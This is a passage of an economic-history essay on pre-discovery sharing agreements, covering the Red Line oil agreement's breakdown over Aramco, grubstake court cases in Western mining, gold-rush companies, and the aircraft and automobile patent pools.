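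The larger partners, though, had plenty of oil elsewhere and worried about a glut, so insurance was not the main attraction for Anglo-Persian, Shell and the Americans. Fitzgerald (1991), in *Compagnie Française des Pétroles and the Defense of the Red Line Regime*, argues that they valued the clause as a safe way to keep much of the region's oil in the ground. CFP had no other significant source of oil and wanted to develop the area quickly. So although the companies had agreed on percentages, they disagreed about how much oil they wanted to find.

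### The first new finds went to an outsider

Gulf Oil, one of the original American partners, had a claim to a concession in Bahrain, but the clause prevented it from developing the concession alone. Standard Oil of California (Socal, now Chevron), which had not signed the agreement, took over the concession in 1928. *Establishing the American Presence in the Middle East*, a chapter of a US report on multinational oil companies, describes Socal's purchase as a consequence of the Red Line Agreement. Gulf's compliance is weak evidence of what a winner would do, because Gulf gave up only an island where no one had yet found oil.

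Socal struck oil in Bahrain in late May 1932. The following spring it beat IPC to a concession in al-Hasa, the eastern province of Saudi Arabia, after IPC's partners failed to agree on a bid. The agreement may also have hurt them because of how the king chose among companies. Bin Salman (2002), in *King 'Abd al-'Aziz' Negotiations with Concessionaire Oil Companies in Saudi Arabia*, writes that he turned to American companies partly because many were independent of the Red Line.

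These finds did not test the clause, since Socal owed the partners nothing. But Jersey Standard, Socony and Shell sold oil products in Asia and feared that Socal, which had no sales network there, would cut prices to find buyers. They wanted to buy Socal out, preferably after moving Bahrain and al-Hasa outside the line so that they would not have to share the purchase with CFP.

CFP refused to move the line in 1934. It allowed the Americans to negotiate with Socal only if they offered every partner its share of whatever they bought. Fitzgerald found that Anglo-Persian, Shell, Jersey Standard and Socony then secretly agreed to extend the no-competition rules to Socal's concessions if they acquired them. This agreement clearly implied leaving CFP out.

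A year later CFP's president, Ernest Mercier, agreed in principle to exclude Bahrain from the Red Line area and to give up CFP's 23.75 per cent claim on al-Hasa. In return CFP would pay less for its Iraqi crude and get back its share of IPC's surplus cash. Mercier told his executive committee that the company couldn't afford to buy into Socal's concessions and had no refineries for the extra oil. The French government hesitated until he threatened to resign, and approved the deal in October 1935. Jersey Standard then offered CFP an option to buy crude from al-Hasa as well.

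None of this ever applied to the Saudi concession, because the talks with Socal collapsed. In 1936 Socal gave the Texas Company (Texaco) half of its Bahrain and Arabian operations in exchange for half of Texaco's sales network in Asia. Mercier had nearly traded a claim to what proved to be some of the richest oil land in the world for a discount on Iraqi oil. Fitzgerald nevertheless considers him realistic. In Fitzgerald's view, the agreement was only an "inter-company truce held in place by a momentary balance of market power", and CFP needed the other companies to keep finding it useful.

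The joint finds caused much less trouble. The first pipeline from Kirkuk to the Mediterranean opened in 1935, and IPC delivered crude to its shareholders. Its associated company found oil in Qatar in 1940. The partners broadly honoured the agreement for these fields until the war, partly because the oil belonged to the joint company from the start.

### How the war gave two partners a way out

When France fell in 1940, Britain's Custodian of Enemy Property took control of CFP's shares in IPC, a London company. The British authorities also took control of Gulbenkian's shares, because he was living in Vichy France. In September IPC asked lawyers what this meant for the 1928 agreement. They advised that it had been "frustrated", the English legal term for a contract that ends because an unforeseen event has made it impossible or illegal to perform. The remaining partners decided to carry on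 as if the agreement were still in force.

The partners did not keep to all of the agreement. Conlin reports that while CFP and Gulbenkian were shut out, the other partners took more Iraqi oil than their quotas allowed. But American officials still treated the self-denying clause as binding. In 1943 Murray told the Secretary of State that it prevented Jersey Standard and Socony from seeking their own concessions in the area (*Memorandum by the Adviser on Political Relations (Murray)*).

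By the end of the war, Socal and Texaco's Saudi venture had become the Arabian-American Oil Company (Aramco). It had huge reserves but, as TIME explained, too few outlets for the oil, while Jersey Standard and Socony had outlets in Europe and little oil to supply them. In July 1946 the two companies began serious negotiations to join Aramco. In December they arranged to take 40 per cent of it, 30 for Jersey Standard and 10 for Socony.

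The table shows how the partners should have divided that 40 per cent under the 1928 percentages.

| Partner | Share of IPC | Share of Aramco under the 1928 terms | Share of Aramco received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jersey Standard and Socony | 23.75% | 9.5% | 40% |
| Anglo-Iranian (formerly Anglo-Persian) | 23.75% | 9.5% | 0 |
| Royal Dutch-Shell | 23.75% | 9.5% | 0 |
| CFP | 23.75% | 9.5% | 0 |
| Gulbenkian | 5% | 2% | 0 |
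| Total | 100% | 40% | 40% |

Keeping the agreement would have meant giving up about three-quarters of what the two American companies were buying. They also had little to fear from breaking it. In the repeated game between prospectors, a winner pays because he doesn't want to lose his share of later finds. But Jersey Standard and Socony would keep their shares in Iraq whatever happened to the clause, and they could hardly expect their partners to find and share as much oil as there was in Saudi Arabia.

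To take shares in Aramco, the other partners would have had to pay a matching part of the costs, which Conlin puts at no less than $107 million for CFP before it received any oil. In the second quarter of 1947, France was using American aid to pay for 51 per cent of its crude imports. Pierre Guillaumat, the head of its fuel directorate, wrote that year that France had neither the need nor the capital for the Saudi venture. CFP probably could not have used the right to invest that it lost, but it could still demand compensation for giving it up.

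Socal's 1933 concession may have posed another obstacle, since it supposedly had a secret rider that barred the company from bringing in non-American companies. Conlin doubts that the Saudi king was serious about this condition, if he asked for it at all.

### The legal argument and the lawsuit

Jersey Standard and Socony told their partners in September 1946 that the agreement was void. They argued, as IPC's lawyers had six years earlier, that CFP and Gulbenkian had legally become enemies and that a contract with an enemy could not continue. They added that if they kept honouring the clause, the US Department of Justice might prosecute them under the Sherman Act, the law against restraints on competition.

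The first argument is hard to reconcile with the Americans' own conduct. The partners had treated the agreement as in force for years, and the Americans gave it up only when it kept them out of Aramco. Still, the 1940 advice shows that they had not invented the argument for that purpose. The antitrust risk was also real. The government had broken up the old Standard Oil under the same act in 1911, and a Senate committee was investigating the industry. But the clause had been just as restrictive in 1928, and State Department officials knew that the companies could use such fears as an excuse. A CFP official wrote "prétextes!" in the margin of a report on these arguments.

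CFP and Gulbenkian replied that the agreement was still valid and entitled them to their share of the Saudi concession. France protested to Washington and London in January 1947, and its diplomats maintained that the agreement was a commitment between governments. A 41-page State Department review rejected this and called the clause a private business arrangement. The department had followed the original negotiations closely, but according to the review, it had only refrained from objecting to the result. In 1928, however, the American companies had cabled their London lawyers that the department had approved.

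Anglo-Iranian had as much right to complain as CFP. In September 1946 it said it considered the agreement still in force, but in November, after taking legal advice, it changed its position. On 20 December it signed a contract to sell Jersey Standard and Socony about 133 million tons of oil over 20 years, which was more than a quarter of its production. *Arabian Oil Concession* (Press, 1947) reported a French spokesman's view that the deal had compensated the British. The British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, replied that it was a commercial transaction between companies (Hansard, 1947). The timing supports the French reading, and Conlin writes that the Americans had bought Anglo-Iranian off.

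CFP and Gulbenkian sued the other groups and IPC in London early in 1947. No judge ruled on whether the war had ended the agreement. The suit was useful chiefly as a threat, because a hearing would have exposed how much profit the partners had made from IPC and how they had hidden it. Jersey Standard and Socony wanted to keep this from the US Senate and from Middle Eastern governments that were already asking for a larger share. Orville Harden of Jersey Standard called the French position "essentially an effort to extort some kind of pay-off under threat of reprisals".

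### The settlement of November 1948

CFP wanted more oil from Iraq above all. Its partners were in no hurry to expand production there, and now had less reason to because so much oil was available elsewhere. By July 1947 CFP had got most of what it wanted. The partners would build a 30-inch pipeline from Iraq by 1952, and a company that wanted more than its allotted share of the crude could take it by compensating the others. Jersey Standard had also let CFP into a Venezuelan venture, which was to supply a million tons in 1947 and another million in 1948.

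Gulbenkian then held out for more than a year. He wanted Saudi oil, or else free Iraqi crude on top of his 5 per cent. CFP considered an ultimatum that September that the others would go ahead without him, but English law protected him as a minority shareholder. He eventually got an extra 250,000 tons of crude a year and some guarantees. The parties signed between 1:30 and 2:00 a.m. on 3 November 1948, eight hours before the latest postponement of the court case ran out.

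The new agreement removed the restriction on separate ventures and left the whole 40 per cent of Aramco with the Americans. French historians such as André Nouschi and Philippe Tristani have called this a defeat for France. Conlin disagrees, arguing that CFP could not have paid for a Saudi share and might otherwise have been left with a stagnating Iraqi business.

The partners that gained a share of Saudi oil evaded the agreement from 1946 and renegotiated it in 1948. They gave the other partners some compensation, but in oil from elsewhere and on terms that depended on how much trouble each could make. Gulbenkian did well, although his claim was about a fifth the size of CFP's.

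The joint concessions outlasted the agreement. The partners continued to work together in Iraq after 1948, and their group made large finds in Abu Dhabi in the 1960s. Iraq was never a party to the agreement. In 1946 its economics minister asked the partners to honour an old promise of a 10 per cent Iraqi stake. Gulbenkian proposed granting it, but CFP refused to consider this and almost nobody else supported it. Iraq took back the undeveloped 99 per cent of the concession area in 1961 and nationalised the rest of IPC's Iraqi assets in 1972.

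## Grubstakes and gold-rush companies

The Red Line partners could all afford to look for oil, but many prospectors in the American West could not afford the food, tools and blasting powder they needed for weeks in the mountains, and they earned nothing if they found nothing. Some relied on a grubstake, which is supplies or money given to a prospector in return for a share of whatever is found. In Idaho's Coeur d'Alene district, the backer usually provided a burro and a month's provisions, according to the University of Idaho's *Manuscript Group 367*, a history that accompanies one mining company's records. The backer often got half, and courts presumed equal shares if the parties had not set any, but one deal described below gave the backer an eighth and another left the prospector only a third.

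In a grubstake, the backer bought a share of any find by paying for the prospector's outfit. Only the prospector could find anything, so this was not mutual insurance like the deal between neighbouring prospectors. A grubstake was safer for the prospector than a loan, since he owed nothing if he found nothing. The backer took a gamble with acceptable odds. Suppose an outfit costs 2 and gives a prospector a one-in-twenty chance of finding a claim worth 100. A half share in anything he finds is worth 2.5 to the backer on average. The backer will lose his money nineteen times out of twenty, but a merchant who outfits twenty such men has about a 64 per cent chance of at least one find.

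By the time the prospector found something, however, he had eaten the provisions, and he might be several days' travel from the backer, who could not see what he was doing. The hope of another grubstake gave him little reason to pay, since a man with a rich mine could buy his own provisions. The backer therefore needed a court to enforce the agreement.

### The Bunker Hill mine

In August 1885 two merchants in Murray, Idaho, John T. Cooper and Origin O. Peck, outfitted Noah Kellogg to look for gold along the South Fork of the Coeur d'Alene River. Kellogg promised them half of every claim he discovered. In September he found an outcrop of lead and silver ore. According to the University of Idaho history, he did not know what the ore was worth and showed it to Philip O'Rourke, a former miner who did. O'Rourke was prospecting on a grubstake from a different backer.

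A prospector acquired a claim on public land by "locating" it, which meant marking out the ground, posting a notice and recording it. The Denver Public Library holds a photograph of the notice for the Bunker Hill claim. O'Rourke signed the notice, and Kellogg's name was apparently added as a witness. On paper, then, Kellogg had not located the claim and did not owe his backers half of it.

Cooper and Peck sued, alleging that Kellogg had discovered the ground himself and put up his own notice, then brought O'Rourke along to take it down and locate the claim again in O'Rourke's name. Kellogg and O'Rourke replied that O'Rourke had discovered the Bunker Hill alone. A jury answered a list of factual questions, and the trial judge adopted some of its answers and added findings of his own. He found that Kellogg had known about the ore while he was under contract to the merchants, and that the two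 men had located the claim for their joint benefit. Kellogg therefore owned half of the claim, regardless of whose name was on the notice, and his backers owned half of his share.

The Idaho Supreme Court upheld this judgment in *Cooper v. Kellogg* in February 1887. The judges thought the evidence supported only one conclusion. They wrote that if the two prospectors had acted in good faith, it was unfortunate that the men's own account of their dealings carried "many badges of fraud".

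The backers thus received a quarter of the mine, although Kellogg had promised them half of whatever he found. If he could have located the claim alone, they lost half of their due share because he took on a partner. But if he needed O'Rourke to tell him what he had found, half the claim may have been a reasonable exchange for the advice. The University of Idaho history gives different figures, half of the Bunker Hill and a quarter of the neighbouring Sullivan claim. The judgment is better evidence of what the court ordered, though a private settlement could have changed the holdings afterwards.

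Later in 1887 Simeon Reed bought the claims and a mill for $750,000. If Cooper and Peck still held only their quarter of the Bunker Hill, their share would have been less than $187,500, since the price also covered the Sullivan claim and the mill. That would still have been many times what a prospector's outfit cost, which helps explain why Kellogg didn't want to pay it.

The most famous grubstake seems to have gone more smoothly. Horace Tabor had followed Colorado's mining booms for nearly two decades and, according to the publisher's summary of the biography *Horace Tabor*, was living in remote Oro City, near the later site of Leadville. He outfitted two prospectors, George Hook and August Rische, who found silver on Fryer Hill in May 1878, at what became the Little Pittsburg mine. Tabor's fortune dates from that strike, so he evidently got his share. The usual story gives him a third of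 the mine for a small quantity of groceries and mentions no lawsuit. Smith (1989), in an article also called *Horace Tabor*, warns that legend and fact about him are now hard to separate. The exact sums in popular accounts, for both the groceries and the fortune, therefore deserve little trust.

### Why an unwritten deal could bind

Partners often made these deals orally, and the prospector usually staked the claim in his own name. This should have made the deals hard for the backer to enforce, because American states had statutes of frauds, which void a contract to sell land unless it is in writing.

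Courts got round the requirement that land sales be in writing by asking what the parties owned when they made the deal. A prospector who has found nothing has no land to sell. He and his backer are agreeing to acquire a claim together, and the backer becomes a part-owner as soon as the prospector locates it. In *Feusner v. Farley* (1959), the Wyoming Supreme Court used this reasoning to distinguish an earlier case, in which the promise had to be in writing because one party already held title to the land when it was allegedly made. The rule favoured people who agreed early, since an oral promise of half a claim could be enforceable if the prospector made it the day before the discovery and void if he made it after he had located the claim.

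Even when the notice named only the prospector, the court could treat him as a trustee, someone who holds legal title to property that belongs wholly or partly to another person. It could order him to sign over the backer's part or keep holding it for the backer. This is how Cooper and Peck could win a quarter of a claim whose notice did not name them.

In *Meylette v. Brennan* (1894), the Colorado Supreme Court applied the rule to a man who had located the Monte Cristo lode in Pitkin County. His backer claimed a one-eighth share under an oral agreement. The locator argued that the agreement had to be in writing, and lost.

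Oral agreements still had to be proved, and friendship between prospectors was not proof. *Windmuller v. Clarkson* (1904), heard by a federal judge in Alaska, involved a party of prospectors who had joined a rush to the Susitna River. They had split up, agreeing that whoever found a gold-bearing creek would stake claims on it for the others. Those who went upstream found gold on Valdez Creek, located claims jointly for themselves and staked one for Windmuller, who had gone downstream. His claim was worthless, so he sued for a fifth of their valuable ones.

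The judge refused because sharing food and a fire made the men companions but not business partners. He required "clear, convincing, and satisfactory evidence" before he would take property from the people who had located it. On the evidence he accepted, the party had promised each member a place on the creek and had kept that promise, but an absent member could still draw a bad place. The exploratory oil units left their members with a similar risk, since a company with barren ground got nothing from its neighbours' wells.

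### When the backer lost

The contract also had to be in force when the prospector made his find. Charles Jones, a prospector with a weakness for drink, promised Sarah Johnstone and her children half of what he acquired in the summer of 1878. In return, she or her husband would bring him to Denver, keep him there for the winter and outfit him in the spring. Jones got his keep for the winter, some money and blankets, and went to Leadville. After a drinking spree, he made similar arrangements with at least two other parties. He finally went prospecting for a group that included George Robinson, helped to discover valuable mines and received about a quarter of them before he died that autumn.

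Johnstone sued for half of Jones's quarter. In *Johnstone v. Robinson and Others* (1881), the federal circuit court in Colorado ruled that she owned none of it. Jones had said during the year that he expected to give her family something, but the judge gave more weight to the fact that he had abandoned her deal for one with Robinson, whose group paid for the expedition that found the mines. The judge left open whether she could claim compensation from Jones or his estate for breach of contract. That would have been a much weaker right than a share of the mines, especially since Jones was dead and his heirs were unknown.

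The rule protected later backers, who would have been reluctant to outfit anyone still bound by an earlier promise. But it also let prospectors escape their agreements. A prospector who had heard good news about a piece of ground could accept a new outfit on better terms before going to look at it. His first backer would be left with a claim for damages that the prospector probably could not pay. Colorado's courts also turned away some backers who had not supplied what they promised.

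A grubstake also limited the backer's risk to the outfit he provided, because the prospector could not run up debts in the backer's name. A partner in a working mine had no such protection. In *Henderson v. Curtis*, the Oklahoma Supreme Court (1936) considered three investors who had each agreed to put in $550 to develop mining claims in New Mexico. The manager hired a labourer, William Curtis, who sued the investors for $164.25. The investors called their agreement a grubstake, but the court disagreed, quoting Lindley's treatise on mining law, which confines the term to searching for mines and locating them. The investors had also planned to work and sell the mines, so they were partners and owed Curtis his money.

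The distinction also affected what happened after a discovery. Lindley's treatise explains that the parties to a grubstake owned the claim together, but neither had to help the other develop it unless they had agreed otherwise. The grubstake itself left open who would pay for the mining.

### Making concealment expensive

A prospector who hid a find and lost in court normally gave up only what he already owed, which was a poor deterrent. If he had promised half, he kept the other half whether he shared the find honestly or hid it and lost in court, and he kept everything if he got away with it. By cheating, he risked only legal fees and his reputation.

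One backer in New Mexico, Henry Lockhart, had a better contract. His prospector was to receive a third of any find but would forfeit it for any fraud. In 1893 the prospector posted a notice on a promising claim, which gave him 90 days to complete the legal steps, including sinking a shaft. He conspired with other men to let the deadline pass, and on 23 October they claimed the same ground for themselves under a new name. In *Lockhart v. Washington Gold and Silver Mining Company* (1911), the court ruled that the new owners had to hold the mine in trust for Lockhart, including those who had not known about the fraud but had used the conspirators as their agents. It also ruled that the prospector had forfeited his third.

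Suppose the claim is worth 100 and the prospector has the same square-root utility as in the earlier examples. With such a clause, taking his third honestly gives him a utility of 5.77, while cheating gives him 10 if he gets away with it and nothing if he doesn't. He would need at least a 58 per cent chance of getting away with it for cheating to be worthwhile, and a higher chance if he had to split the claim with accomplices. The clause did not stop Lockhart's prospector, though, and the dispute over who owned the mine went to the US Supreme Court and took more than 17 years to settle.

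### A scintillator for half a hill

Prospectors still made grubstake agreements during the uranium boom of the 1950s, when their equipment included radiation detectors. In December 1954 Thomas Fontecchio, who worked for the federal tax service in Denver, took his brother John and three other men prospecting in Fremont County, Colorado. He brought a scintillator, a sensitive radiation detector, which he owned with four partners. It reacted strongly on a slope called Soapy Hill. On the drive home the men agreed that the scintillator's owners would get half of any claims located there, and the five who made the discovery would get the other half.

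They already knew the hill was radioactive, so this was not quite an ex ante agreement. But a strong reading did not prove there was uranium worth mining, and the richest ore could lie some distance away. Prospectors therefore staked the whole area before spending money on drilling.

John Fontecchio's friend Elmer Smaller bought a Geiger counter on the first business day after New Year's Eve. On 8 January the two men began locating claims. They eventually located 22, in their own names and that of a third member of the outing. The tax men, who could not take formal leave from January to mid-April, heard rumours of the claims only in late March. Thomas testified that his brother had told him in a low voice, "Don't worry, Tom, I'm looking after your interest."

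In *Smaller v. Leach* (1957), the Colorado Supreme Court held that the scintillator's owners had a half interest in all 22 claims. Buying their own instrument did not free the men who staked the claims from the deal, since they had gone to Soapy Hill only because of the scintillator's readings. The court held that the parties owed each other good faith and that those who staked the claims held them in trust for the others. Thomas got 20 per cent, 10 as a part-owner of the scintillator and 10 as a discoverer. The other four owners got 10 per cent each. The three defendants got 13⅓ per cent each, because they had bought the fifth discoverer's share.

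The victory brought in little money at first. The defendants had already opened a mine and shipped ore, but the trial court found that expenses had left nothing to distribute. The Supreme Court ordered the trial court to redo the accounts and include $5,500 that the defendants had received for options to buy the claims.

We cannot tell from these cases how often prospectors cheated, because court reports heavily overrepresent disputes and valuable discoveries. Most grubstaked prospectors presumably found nothing, which left their backers nothing to sue over. A backer who was paid as promised had no reason to go to court, and a small find would not have covered the legal fees. Court reports also leave out frauds in which the backer never heard about the mine.

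### The companies of 1849

During the California gold rush, men who planned to travel west together formed companies, often by buying equal shares in the wagons, animals and provisions, and many agreed to pool what they earned after they arrived. Four Missourians promised in April 1849 to share equally whatever they made from gold or "any other occupation". The legal historian Reid, in *Tied to the Elephant*, also describes companies in which some members stayed home and paid for others to go. One Missouri slaveholder became a full partner by sending an enslaved man, Sandy, in his place.

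There is no reliable count of how many companies lasted. Reid found that almost all the overland companies broke up on the trail, and that even those that reached California intact tended to break up before they started mining. Companies that came by sea usually dissolved on the beach, with the property they had bought together still around them. One traveller's claim that only two of all the overland companies were still together in the goldfields is hearsay, but it is consistent with the diaries.

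Many companies broke up for reasons that had nothing to do with gold. They were too large, their wagons travelled at different speeds, their draught animals died, and men who had been friends in Missouri could not stand one another by the time they reached Nevada. Sometimes members used the contract as an excuse. In one party of five, the contract required the company's physician to put any outside earnings into the common fund. Two members demanded a division of the property because a third man had hired himself out to another company, although the clause did not mention him. A member who stayed behind suspected that they had other reasons.

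The best-documented case is the California Association, ten men from Monroe, Michigan. Two lawyers put up $2,500 each. In return the men promised to work in California for two years and to pay each lawyer a quarter of their net profits. The ten men would divide the other half equally, so each would get 5 per cent. They would owe damages if they deserted, but they posted no bond and pledged only their "Sacred Honor".

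The Association held together across the continent, and its members followed procedure even while they quarrelled. The captain called a meeting before he resigned, and the purser, who also wanted to quit, stayed in his post because nobody would call a meeting for him. But by July 1849, when they were still in Nevada, several members were saying they would not work as a joint company. Reid attributes this mainly to the contract. The men resented giving half their earnings to investors who were not sharing the journey and would keep collecting no matter how many times over they had recovered their money.

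Their complaint made economic sense. Suppose each man could expect to earn 100 in a year. If he stayed, he would receive 50, because the lawyers took half. If he left, he would keep everything, and the lawyers' money had already got him to California. The pool protected him against bad luck, but with square-root utility, a certain 50 is worth the same as an even chance of 200 or nothing, so staying was attractive only if working alone was riskier than that. Often it wasn't, because he could work for wages. Two of the men soon found work in San Francisco at $12 a day. The pool also weakened the incentive to dig, because a member kept only five cents of each extra dollar he brought in.

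Two men left at Suttersville in August 1849, and another left a few days after the company reached the diggings. The rest helped build a dam so they could mine the riverbed, earned "hardly living wages" and voted in September to go to San Francisco. By mid-October only three remained. In March 1850 the purser wrote that he and one companion were in San Jose and that he did not know where the others were.

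Reid considers the Association a success for contract law, since it outlasted nearly all its rivals with no court to enforce its agreement, but it is a less encouraging precedent for sharing agreements. The men kept the rules about meetings and common property, which they needed on the trail, better than the promise to pool earnings, which they no longer needed in California. None of them is known to have struck it rich before the pool broke up, so we can't tell whether a winner would have paid.

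The investors had almost nobody to enforce their agreements. Umbeck (1977), in *The California Gold Rush*, explains that the military governor abolished the Mexican rules for acquiring mining land in February 1848 without replacing them, and that California had no federal district court until September 1850. The army could not keep order either, because soldiers paid $7 a month were deserting to look for gold. A court might not have helped much anyway, because the lawyers who backed the California Association had bought a share of ten men's wages and gold dust, and the men could leave with both. The judges in *Cooper v. Kellogg*, by contrast, could award part of a mine, which could not be moved during the dispute.

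## Patent pools that covered future inventions

A patent pool is an agreement by which several patent owners license their patents to one another or jointly to others. Any number of companies can use an invention at once, so inventors don't need to divide it the way a mine can be divided, which is how Cooper and Peck could win a quarter of the Bunker Hill. Inventors bargain instead over who may use what and at what price.

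Most pools deal mainly with inventions that already exist, and many began as a way to end lawsuits. American sewing-machine makers formed the first in 1856, built around nine patents that a manufacturer needed to make an up-to-date machine. *Patent Pools and the Direction of Innovation* (Lampe and Moser, 2011) dates its end to 1877. The owners knew which patents they were contributing, much as oil companies know their wells when they bargain after drilling.

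A patent pool covers future inventions only if it has a grant-back, a duty to license future patents to the pool or its members. Companies then give up some control over inventions before they know who will make the important ones. Lerner, Strojwas and Tirole collected the contracts of 63 pools formed between 1895 and 2001 for *The Design of Patent Pools* (2005). Their figures imply that about 45 per cent had a grant-back.

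### The aircraft agreement of 1917

The Wright brothers kept their aeroplane level by twisting its wings, and their patent claimed any method that moved the two wings' edges in opposite directions. Glenn Curtiss, a rival manufacturer, used hinged flaps instead. The Wrights sued him in 1909 and won in 1914, but Curtiss then made a small change to his controls, which forced them to start again. By early 1917 the Wright-Martin Company, which had taken over the patent, was threatening to sue other manufacturers. It demanded $1,000 per aircraft and sometimes got it, according to *Property Rights, Progress, and the Aircraft Patent Agreement* (Bittlingmayer, 1988).

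In January 1917, the secretaries of war and the navy asked for a settlement because some firms were reluctant to accept military contracts while they might be sued. After the United States entered the war in April, a government advisory committee on aeronautics proposed that the manufacturers license their patents to one another. Wright-Martin held out for large royalties until Congress passed legislation that would have let the government take the patents. The government also offered rewards; according to *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy*, an account on a website about the Wright brothers, Wright-Martin and Curtiss won multi-million-dollar contracts as soon as they agreed.

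The same website's *Patent Wars Sidebar* disputes that the patents were holding up production. It says that manufacturers had repeatedly told the government they could fill larger orders, and that European firms typically paid more than the 5 per cent royalty Wright-Martin wanted. If so, the government was bargaining for cheaper aircraft as well as an end to its suppliers' patent disputes. Either way, the owners of the two main patents did not accept these terms freely.

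The companies formed the Manufacturers Aircraft Association on 24 July 1917, according to *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma*, a Business History Conference paper. Each of the eight founding members paid $1,000 to join and $200 for every aircraft it built.

| Recipient | Amount per aircraft | When payment stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Wright-Martin | $135 | At $2 million, or when the Wright patent expired |
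| Curtiss | $40, rising to $175 once payments to Wright-Martin stopped | At $2 million, or when the Curtiss patent expired in 1933 |
| The association | $25 | Continued after 1933 at a lower rate |

These payments settled an old quarrel between companies that already held valuable patents. After newspapers attacked the "aircraft trust" and the navy secretary again raised the possibility of taking the patents, the association halved the royalties. Both companies still collected their full $2 million.

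Members committed in advance to license every future patent on aircraft structures to all the others, normally without charge. An owner could ask for a royalty if the invention performed a new function, made a known idea commercially usable for the first time, was otherwise "of striking character", or had been expensive enough to develop or buy to justify one. Three arbitrators decided whether the owner deserved a royalty and how much it should be, and nobody could appeal their decision to the courts. The association's board chose one arbitrator, the owner chose another, and those two chose the third.

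Members brought 159 patents to arbitration between 1929 and 1935. The arbitrators granted payment for 51, refused it for 87, and had apparently not yet decided the rest. The payments were probably modest. Members had paid $4.36 million in royalties by 1933, of which Wright and Curtiss received $4 million and all other patent owners combined received $360,000.

### Why the promise had to come first

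Bittlingmayer offers an explanation for why the manufacturers included future patents. Charging for an invention discourages some companies from using it, even though their use would cost the inventor nothing. Companies that regularly use one another's inventions may therefore all do better by sharing them freely.

Suppose three companies each own a patent that is worth 100 to each of the others. If they share freely, each gains 200 from its rivals' patents. Now suppose they charge royalties and, as in one of Bittlingmayer's examples, each owner collects three-eighths of what its patent could be worth to the others, the users keep three-eighths, and the last quarter is lost. Each company then earns 75 in royalties and keeps 75 of the benefit from its rivals' patents, for a total of 150, so all three prefer free sharing.

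But if one of them makes an invention worth 500 to each of the others, it can earn 375 in royalties and keep 75 of the benefit from their patents, for a total of 450, compared with 200 if it shares. With these numbers, a company would rather charge once its patent is worth about 167 to each of the others, only two-thirds more than an ordinary one. If companies could decide after each invention whether to put it in the pool, they would keep the better ones out, and Bittlingmayer expects that the pool would gradually unravel.

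If the three companies instead decide before anyone knows who will make the big invention, and each has an equal chance, free sharing is worth an average of 467 to each and charging is worth 350. All of them would therefore sign, including the eventual winner. Unlike the prospectors' split, this agreement benefits even companies that don't mind risk, because it lets more of them use the invention.

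Members of the aircraft agreement could leave at any time, however, as long as patents already in the pool stayed there. A company that expected a breakthrough could therefore have left before it had a patent to contribute, although Bittlingmayer records no member that did so.

The agreement also excluded engines and instruments. Bittlingmayer suggests that a single supplier usually held the important patents on such parts, so patent owners were less likely to block one another. But the exclusion meant that the agreement didn't cover the jet engine, one of the most important inventions in the history of flight.

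Even for aircraft structures, members shared the right to use inventions, but each company kept the profits from the aircraft it sold. Douglas had built 93 per cent of the aircraft in US airline fleets in 1944, and the agreement gave its competitors no claim on those sales. This probably made the promise to share inventions much easier to keep, but it also makes the agreement weaker evidence that a winner would hand over money.

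### An antitrust case after 55 years

By 1935 the association had survived at least four major public investigations, and one of its representatives counted twenty. That year a federal commission called it "the very antithesis of monopoly". But the Department of Justice's *Complaint* (1972) accused the association and its members of a continuing violation of the Sherman Act, the antitrust law that Jersey Standard and Socony had cited when they abandoned the Red Line Agreement. The government argued that the companies would have spent more on research if they had not had to share the results.

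A year later Donald Baker, an antitrust official, described the agreement as "a sort of insurance arrangement against being out innovated by others". Insurance is one of the main reasons to sign any agreement before the winners are known, but Baker considered it a fault here, because fear of falling behind is one reason companies invent.

Bittlingmayer doubts that the pool could have suppressed much competition. The pool's patents made up only 7.8 per cent of the 1,548 new American patents in the aerospace category between 1968 and 1972. Companies could also compete on price, engineering and parts that the agreement did not cover, and their market shares shifted. Douglas's share of the airline fleet fell from 93 per cent in 1944 to 27 per cent in 1965, while Boeing's rose from less than 1 per cent to 36 per cent.

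The companies agreed to dissolve the association without testing these arguments at a full trial. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Supplementary Order* (1975) dates the final judgment to 12 November 1975. As far as the surviving evidence shows, members had broadly honoured their promise about new patents for more than half a century. The agreement ended because the government, which had once demanded it, came to regard it as illegal.

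### The carmakers' agreement of 1915

W. Benton Crisp, the lawyer who appears to have designed the aircraft pool, borrowed the idea from the car industry. He had represented Henry Ford against George Selden, whose patent purported to cover every petrol-driven car with steering. Selden's licensees paid between $5.8 million and $10 million in royalties before Ford won on appeal in 1911. Welsh's *Patents and Competition in the Automobile Industry* (1948) describes what the manufacturers did next.

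In 1915 most members of the carmakers' trade association agreed to license their patents to one another without royalties. The agreement covered 547 existing patents from 136 companies, and anything the members patented over the next ten years. It left out parts manufacturers, designs that identified a particular company's cars, and patents that applied only to vehicles such as trucks and tractors.

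It also exempted Class B patents, a term whose definition Welsh quotes as "an extraordinary patent of a revolutionary character". Only one company tried to claim the exemption. The association's patent committee refused, and a board of independent arbitrators unanimously upheld the refusal.

Two important manufacturers stayed outside the agreement. One of them, Packard, belonged to the trade association but never signed because it thought its patents were unusually valuable. By 1938 Packard had issued 197 licences, usually for a royalty. Buchanan and Tullock's argument implies that a company has little reason to accept equal terms if it already expects to contribute more than it receives.

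Ford also stayed out but licensed its patents free to anyone who asked, member or not. By 1938 it had granted licences under 92 of its own patents and received licences under 515 of other companies' patents, all royalty-free. Ford shared more widely than the members did, but it had not promised anyone that it would continue. Some other manufacturers thought it could do this only because many of its patents were unimportant.

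The members extended the agreement in 1925 and again in 1930, each time only for patents they already held. The 1935 extension kept the 1930 cut-off, and the 1947 extension covered patents owned at the start of 1940. The agreement to share future inventions had therefore lasted only ten years, although the pool itself continued. Papers Past's *Factories and Patents*, a New Zealand newspaper report from 1930, describes American trade executives giving the agreement a prize for public service, five years after it stopped covering future inventions.

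Welsh does not explain why the members stopped sharing new patents. Perhaps the larger companies had come to expect more from their own research than from the other members' patents. General Motors, for example, stayed in the pool but adopted policies for recent inventions that had much the same effect as Packard's. The pool mattered less as its older patents expired. In the late 1930s, an association witness told a congressional inquiry that the pool's remaining patents were not very valuable.

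### What an exemption for great inventions does

The two agreements treated an exceptional invention quite differently.

| | Cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Period in which new patents were covered | 1915–1925 | 1917–1975 |
| Exceptional inventions | Left out of the pool | Open to members for a royalty set by arbitrators |
| Known claims | 1 | 159 (1929–1935) |
| Known claims accepted | 0 | 51 |

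The carmakers promised to share their ordinary patents but not revolutionary ones. A member that patented something revolutionary could have refused to license it to anyone and still used everybody else's ordinary patents. The agreement offered almost no protection to a company worried that a rival's invention might put it out of business.

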